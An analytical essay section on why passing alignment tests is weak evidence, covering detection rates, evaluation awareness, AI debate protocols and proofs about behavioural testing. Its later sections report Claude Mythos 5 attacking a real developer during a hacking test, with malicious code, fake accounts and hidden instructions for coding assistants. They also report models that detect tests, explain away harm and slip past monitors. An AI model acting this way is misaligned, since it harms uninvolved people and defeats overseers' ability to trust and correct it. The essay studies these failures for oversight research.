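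<!-- Note to the editor: this section does not use S5 (the forum post on Marks et al.). The researcher's note says the tool had ruled out the underlying paper and asks you to confirm that the post may be used, and no confirmation was included. The account of that study rests on S9 instead, so it leaves out what each of the four teams could access and which of them found the objective. -->

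## Why a failure to object may not mean agreement

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra without knowing how reliable its tests were, because the tests had found a problem. When tests find no problem, that is good evidence that none exists only if the tests were likely to find one. Under a counterexample-or-concede rule, an overseer who finds no counterexample must accept the learned objective, whether the search was thorough or careless.

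### Four ways to reach acceptance

The overseer may have nothing to object to because the learned and intended objectives match. If they don't match, three things can still lead the overseer to accept the learned objective.

The search may miss the counterexample. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its Claude models had broken into real computer systems, and reported three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had overlooked a set of transcripts, and a fourth case turned up there in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but a scan that catches only 47% of such cases would still find all four 5% of the time, and the people who designed this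 scan already knew what the four looked like.

The overseer may see the counterexample and mistake it for correct behaviour, like the developers in Friedl and colleagues' example who had no measurements of sunshine.

A system may also behave well only because it detects the test. A system shows *evaluation awareness* if its behaviour depends in any way on signs of a test. Suppose a delivery robot hands over every parcel when someone with a clipboard is watching, but keeps some of them otherwise. An overseer with a clipboard can try every combination of rain, dogs and gates and never see a failure.

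### How far acceptance should move belief

Let p be the probability, before any tests, that the objectives differ. Let d be the *detection rate*, the probability that the overseer objects if they do. If the overseer never objects by mistake, Bayes' theorem gives

P(differ | no objection) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

With an invented p of 30%, the result depends heavily on the detection rate:

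| Detection rate | Probability that the objectives differ, after acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 27.8% |
| 50% | 17.6% |
| 90% | 4.1% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

False alarms weaken the evidence further. An overseer who objects to half of the good systems and half of the bad ones has a detection rate of 50%, but when that overseer accepts a system, the probability stays at 30%.

To object, the overseer needs the system to misbehave during the test, the search to hit a case where it does, and the judge to see that the behaviour is wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the systems with a wrong objective notice the test and behave well throughout. For the rest, the search finds a counterexample 80% of the time, and the overseer recognises it 75% of the time. Of 1,000 systems, 300 of them with a wrong objective, the outcomes would be:

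| Outcome | Systems |
|---|---|
| Accepted: the objectives match | 700 |
| Accepted: the system noticed the test | 150 |
| Accepted: the search missed the counterexample | 30 |
| Accepted: the overseer didn't recognise the counterexample | 30 |
| Rejected | 90 |

The overall detection rate is 30%, and 210 of the 910 accepted systems, or 23%, have a wrong objective. A perfect search would lower that share only to 21%. If no system could notice the test, the share would fall to 15%, even with the imperfect search. An overseer who responds to doubt by running more tests of the same kind may therefore be addressing the smallest part of the problem.

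In practice, d is hard to determine. Researchers have measured it mostly for objectives they planted themselves, and it may be quite different for other objectives.

### Overseers who are unsure or wrong

People can fail to recognize what they are shown, even in simple tasks. In 1992, Lang and Baum reported using membership queries to try to teach a neural network to read handwritten digits. The queries tended to be blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, people answered them inconsistently, and the attempt failed.

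This failure partly motivated *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), which studies two kinds of imperfect teacher. One sometimes replies "I don't know", and the other sometimes gives a wrong answer. An adversary chooses the inputs on which this happens, up to a fixed total. The teacher gives the same reply each time a question is repeated, so the learner can't correct mistakes by asking again and taking the majority answer, as it could if they were independent.

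When the teacher says "I don't know", Angluin and colleagues let the learner classify the doubtful inputs in any way. This is reasonable for a blur that nobody can read, but much less reasonable for something like a chemical procedure written by an AI system, which has a definite answer about whether it is safe even though the overseer may not know it.

A learner can often recover from wrong answers. Suppose the overseer wrongly tells a learner that the robot should keep the parcel when there is both rain and a dog, and the learner builds this into its proposal. If everything else in the proposal is right, that situation is the only counterexample left, so the next equivalence query must return it and the learner can correct the mistake. Angluin and colleagues prove that learners can cope with wrong answers for any class that they could learn efficiently from correct ones, provided that adding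 a short list of exceptions to a member of the class gives another member whose description is not much longer. Finite automata and decision trees are two such classes.

The proof requires a teacher who answers every equivalence query correctly. It protects the learner against mistakes about single cases by relying on the overseer's final "yes", but for real AI systems that "yes" is the overseer's least trustworthy answer.

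### A flaw that nobody can locate

An overseer can also be sure that an argument is wrong without being able to identify the mistake. This happens in *debate*, a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems defend different answers and break their claims into smaller and smaller ones, until a human judge can decide one of them. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports on trials with human debaters, in which many of the questions were physics problems. A dishonest debater could often create what is called the *obfuscated arguments problem* by constructing an argument that had to contain a mistake, although neither side could find it.

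A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick mathematical test proves that the number has smaller factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater denies this by claiming first that the number has no prime factor below X, and second that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably say which, for every X, could find a factor by binary search.

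Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge, who can see that one side relies on a much harder problem than the other. Their physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build such an argument, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, uses it as support, and repeats. If ten such claims support a wrong answer and are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. The argument then almost certainly contains a false claim, but neither debater knows where it is.

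Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 correct steps and a dishonest one has 999 correct steps and one false one. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false step. If the judge misses it, the two arguments look the same. In both debates, one side says the argument is sound and the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere.

Under a "show the flaw or concede" rule, an honest debater who can't find the flaw must concede a claim she knows is false. If the judge instead rejects every argument an opponent calls flawed, a dishonest opponent can defeat every long argument, even the correct ones. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to check or that stay correct unless many steps fail. For example, if a 1,000-step argument could go wrong only when at least 150 steps were false, checking 20 random steps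 would catch a false one in a failed argument at least 96% of the time.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the doubter an easier job. A prover, Alice, defends an answer against an estimator, Bob:

1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
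3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities. If neither of them can locate a mistake, Bob wins, so he never has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer may suspect that a long program has bugs without being able to point to one. The reviewer can express this suspicion as low probabilities, and the programmer has to answer with enough tests to show that it is unreasonable.

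A proof shows that a dishonest Alice cannot win on average, and that Bob does not need much more computation than she does. It constructs Bob's estimates by playing Alice against herself many times and adjusting the estimates until her challenges are no better than coin tosses.

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose an argument needs all 100 of its independent steps to be true. If Bob lowers the probability of each step from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion drops to 37%. An argument that needs any six out of ten independent pieces of evidence is much safer, because lowering the probability of each piece from 90% to 80% lowers that of the conclusion only from 99.8% to 96.7%.

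Alice may be unable to find a stable argument for some true claims. The protocol rejects these claims because it can't distinguish them from false claims with unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, and argue that people should distrust conclusions that depend very precisely on many rough judgments. An early version of their main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which a July 2026 version corrects.

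The guarantee also assumes that an honest Alice can answer her own subclaims correctly, that Bob can match her resources, and that the human judgments at the end are sound. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, Alice can steer the debate towards it. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Even without the theorem, the change of rule is useful to an overseer because it makes "I think there is a 30% chance that this system has a hidden exception" a legitimate move, when it counted for nothing under the old rule.

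### When the system can recognise the test

Debate helps an overseer who has the relevant behaviour in view. If a system behaves differently in tests, there may be nothing to debate. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this case from three premises:

1. The overseer observes the system's behaviour only in a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible objectives include some under which behaviour depends on clues to whether a test is under way.
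3. Two of the possible objectives produce the same behaviour throughout the test and different behaviour outside it.

No test of this kind can tell those two objectives apart. Every response in the test has the same probability under both objectives, so every possible record of the test does too. Any rule that accepts or rejects an objective based on that record will therefore accept both equally often.

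The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, which is close to the premise about rivals in the finite-budget argument. The proof doesn't need the second premise, but the second makes the third believable, because a system that can recognise a test can easily behave well in it and differently elsewhere.

Clues that let the system tell tests from real use also undermine the limits that random testing puts on failure rates. Those limits hold only if the tests come from the same distribution as real use. If the system can tell the two apart, their distributions differ, and running more tests of the same kind won't help.

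In a simulated example, an agent crosses a grid with deadly lava. Every test layout has visible guardrails, but only half the layouts in use have them. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%, so the dangerous agent looked slightly better. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

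Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. It did so perfectly on new prompts. When the announcement was reworded, it gave the right label only 16% of the time, and it usually failed because it no longer kept to the required format. An overseer who varied the wording would have noticed something odd.

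This training rewarded the switch directly, so the experiment shows that a developer can install one, but it provides little evidence about how often one appears when training doesn't directly reward it. Santos-Grueiro therefore goes too far in concluding, from the ease of the training, that we can't rely on a preference for simple solutions to keep such switches out of trained models. Santos-Grueiro is more careful about the theorem, which limits what good behaviour in a test can prove about behaviour elsewhere but does not imply that tests are useless or that well-behaved models are deceptive.

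### Replaying an attack on a real developer

The best recent evidence on how models behave when they misread a test comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Mythos 5 searched the internet for a way in and attacked a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project, created fake accounts to press for the code's approval, and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants.

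The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An evaluator who checked five of those runs at random would have had a 29% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. To find out whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Models on long tasks periodically write a summary of their work and continue from it. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary, each indicating that the developer was a real, unrelated person or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it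 about the situation.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. "Continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying it out.

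Every model in this comparison except Claude Opus 5.5 (six of the seven) often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the developer was real, three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

An overseer who tested Mythos 5 by asking what it should do would have accepted it on these questions, because its answers were right. But those answers were poor evidence of what it would do in the middle of a difficult task. Value alignment verification has the same risk when it relies on a robot's stated preferences.

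Järviniemi and colleagues think "motivated reasoning" contributed to the model's mistake about the developer. When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI assistant in 90% of its answers as evidence that the developer's project was a planted target, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12% of its answers, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although that was the actual year. All the invalid arguments that the researchers catalogued favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

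### Two clean records with different explanations

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They read the models' written reasoning to see why the models sometimes held back.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
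| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

An overseer who needs a counterexample to object would have to accept both Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 on this test. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it couldn't see how to make an attack work. A more capable model with the same inclinations, or the same model with an easier target, might attack. The higher attack rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation, although those models differ in other ways too.

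Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but it may have noticed the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often and attacked much less. The researchers can't tell whether the newer models have better objectives or are just better at spotting tests. Some experimental evidence suggests that knowledge of tests changes behaviour. Großmann cites a 2026 study in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks.

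Suspicion can also distort a result in the other direction, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, the output included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32% might therefore be lower with a real internet connection.

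The researchers still advise evaluators to take such failures seriously. Mythos 5 called real people simulated, and OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. A system that misbehaves whenever it believes it is in a simulation will therefore sometimes misbehave in real use. A failure is a reason to object even if the model suspected a test, but good behaviour under the same suspicion is a much weaker reason to accept.

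### Three ways to learn more from a clean test

One response is to make tests more realistic. Santos-Grueiro proves that the difference between a system's behaviour in tests and in use is at most √(2I), where I is the information its observations contain about which of the two it is in. In a simpler version of the argument, if the best possible guesser could correctly label 55% of an equal mix of tests and real tasks, then no behaviour could be more than 10 percentage points more common in use than in tests. This limit is loose, because guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points would require that the best guesser be right no more than 50.05% of the time. Researchers can show that the guessers they tried did badly, but that doesn't show that every possible guesser would.

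In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. This result is less reassuring if the setting did not seem real to the models.

Fully realistic tests can also put real people at risk. AISI learned how Mythos 5 would behave on the real internet because the model had access to it, and the model targeted a real developer. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

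Another option is to look for evidence inside the system, since two systems that give the same answers for different reasons may differ in their internal activity. Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only tests of behaviour, so it doesn't rule out using internal evidence, but Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools are good enough for guarantees. A model's written reasoning is the easiest such evidence to read, and AISI's investigation depended on it, but the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't verify it. A model may also notice that it is being tested without writing that down. Failure First, a secondary source, attributes a figure of about 29% for this unspoken awareness to Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

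Overseers can also keep watching after release, when the inputs are by definition the real ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for this using that same model, whose most worrying behaviour appeared only in monitored use inside the company, after a 24-hour review. The institute wants testing before release to continue but puts more weight on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

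Monitoring searches for failures in the right place, but somebody still has to recognise them, and by then the damage may be done. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in an incident at Anthropic similar to AISI's, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning presented the attack as part of an exercise. Großmann cites evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know about it, so awareness of the monitor can cause the same problem as evaluation awareness.

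### Which mistake to risk

When the evidence is inconclusive, the overseer can accept a system with the wrong objective or reject one with the right objective. Who has the burden of proof determines which mistake is more common.

Suppose that accepting a wrong system costs L and rejecting a right one costs G. Accepting is then better on average if the probability of a wrong objective is below

G / (L + G).

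In the example of 1,000 systems, that probability was 23% after acceptance. The overseer should accept if a wrong acceptance is three times as bad as a wrong rejection, because the threshold is then 25%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10% and the overseer should reject, even without having seen a failure. At 99 times, the threshold is 1%, and an overseer who starts from 30% would need a detection rate of about 97.6% to justify accepting.

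A counterexample-or-concede rule ignores this calculation and accepts by default, for good reasons. Without assumptions about the hypothesis class, no finite number of tests can prove equivalence, so a developer who must prove it can never release anything. Rejecting every system also has drawbacks, and the people or older programs that would do the work instead haven't been proved to have the intended objective either. The rule also requires objectors to be specific. If vague suspicion were enough, a competitor or a nervous official could easily block any system, and the developer would have nothing to fix. Both sides can check a concrete counterexample and use it to improve the system. Prover-estimator debate illustrates a drawback of rejecting by default, since it rejects true claims whose only arguments are unstable.

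The first argument for making developers show that a system is safe is that they know and control more than outside overseers do. Developers have the training data, the weights and most of the money, while overseers may have a few weeks and limited access. If acceptance is the default, a developer gains from anything that makes failures harder to find, including a system that is good at recognising tests. The default also forces people to concede claims they don't believe, as with the debater who knows that a claim is false but can't locate the error. And withdrawing the product can't undo every harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction from AI a live possibility, wants all AI development to stop until the alignment problem has been solved. Großmann, who quotes this demand, objects that alignment depends on changing people and surroundings, so it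 will never be solved for good.

That objection counts against demanding a final proof, but a developer can meet a weaker requirement. The overseer could require evidence that the tests would probably have caught a wrong objective, and set the threshold by how much harm a mistake would do. For a program that recommends films, an honest search that finds no counterexample may well be enough. For an agent that can change software used by millions of people, the developer might have to show that independent auditors catch most planted saboteurs, that the agent behaves the same when signs of a test are removed, and that someone can stop it quickly. The developer then has a reason to raise the detection rate, because a clean result from a weak test would no longer be enough for a release.
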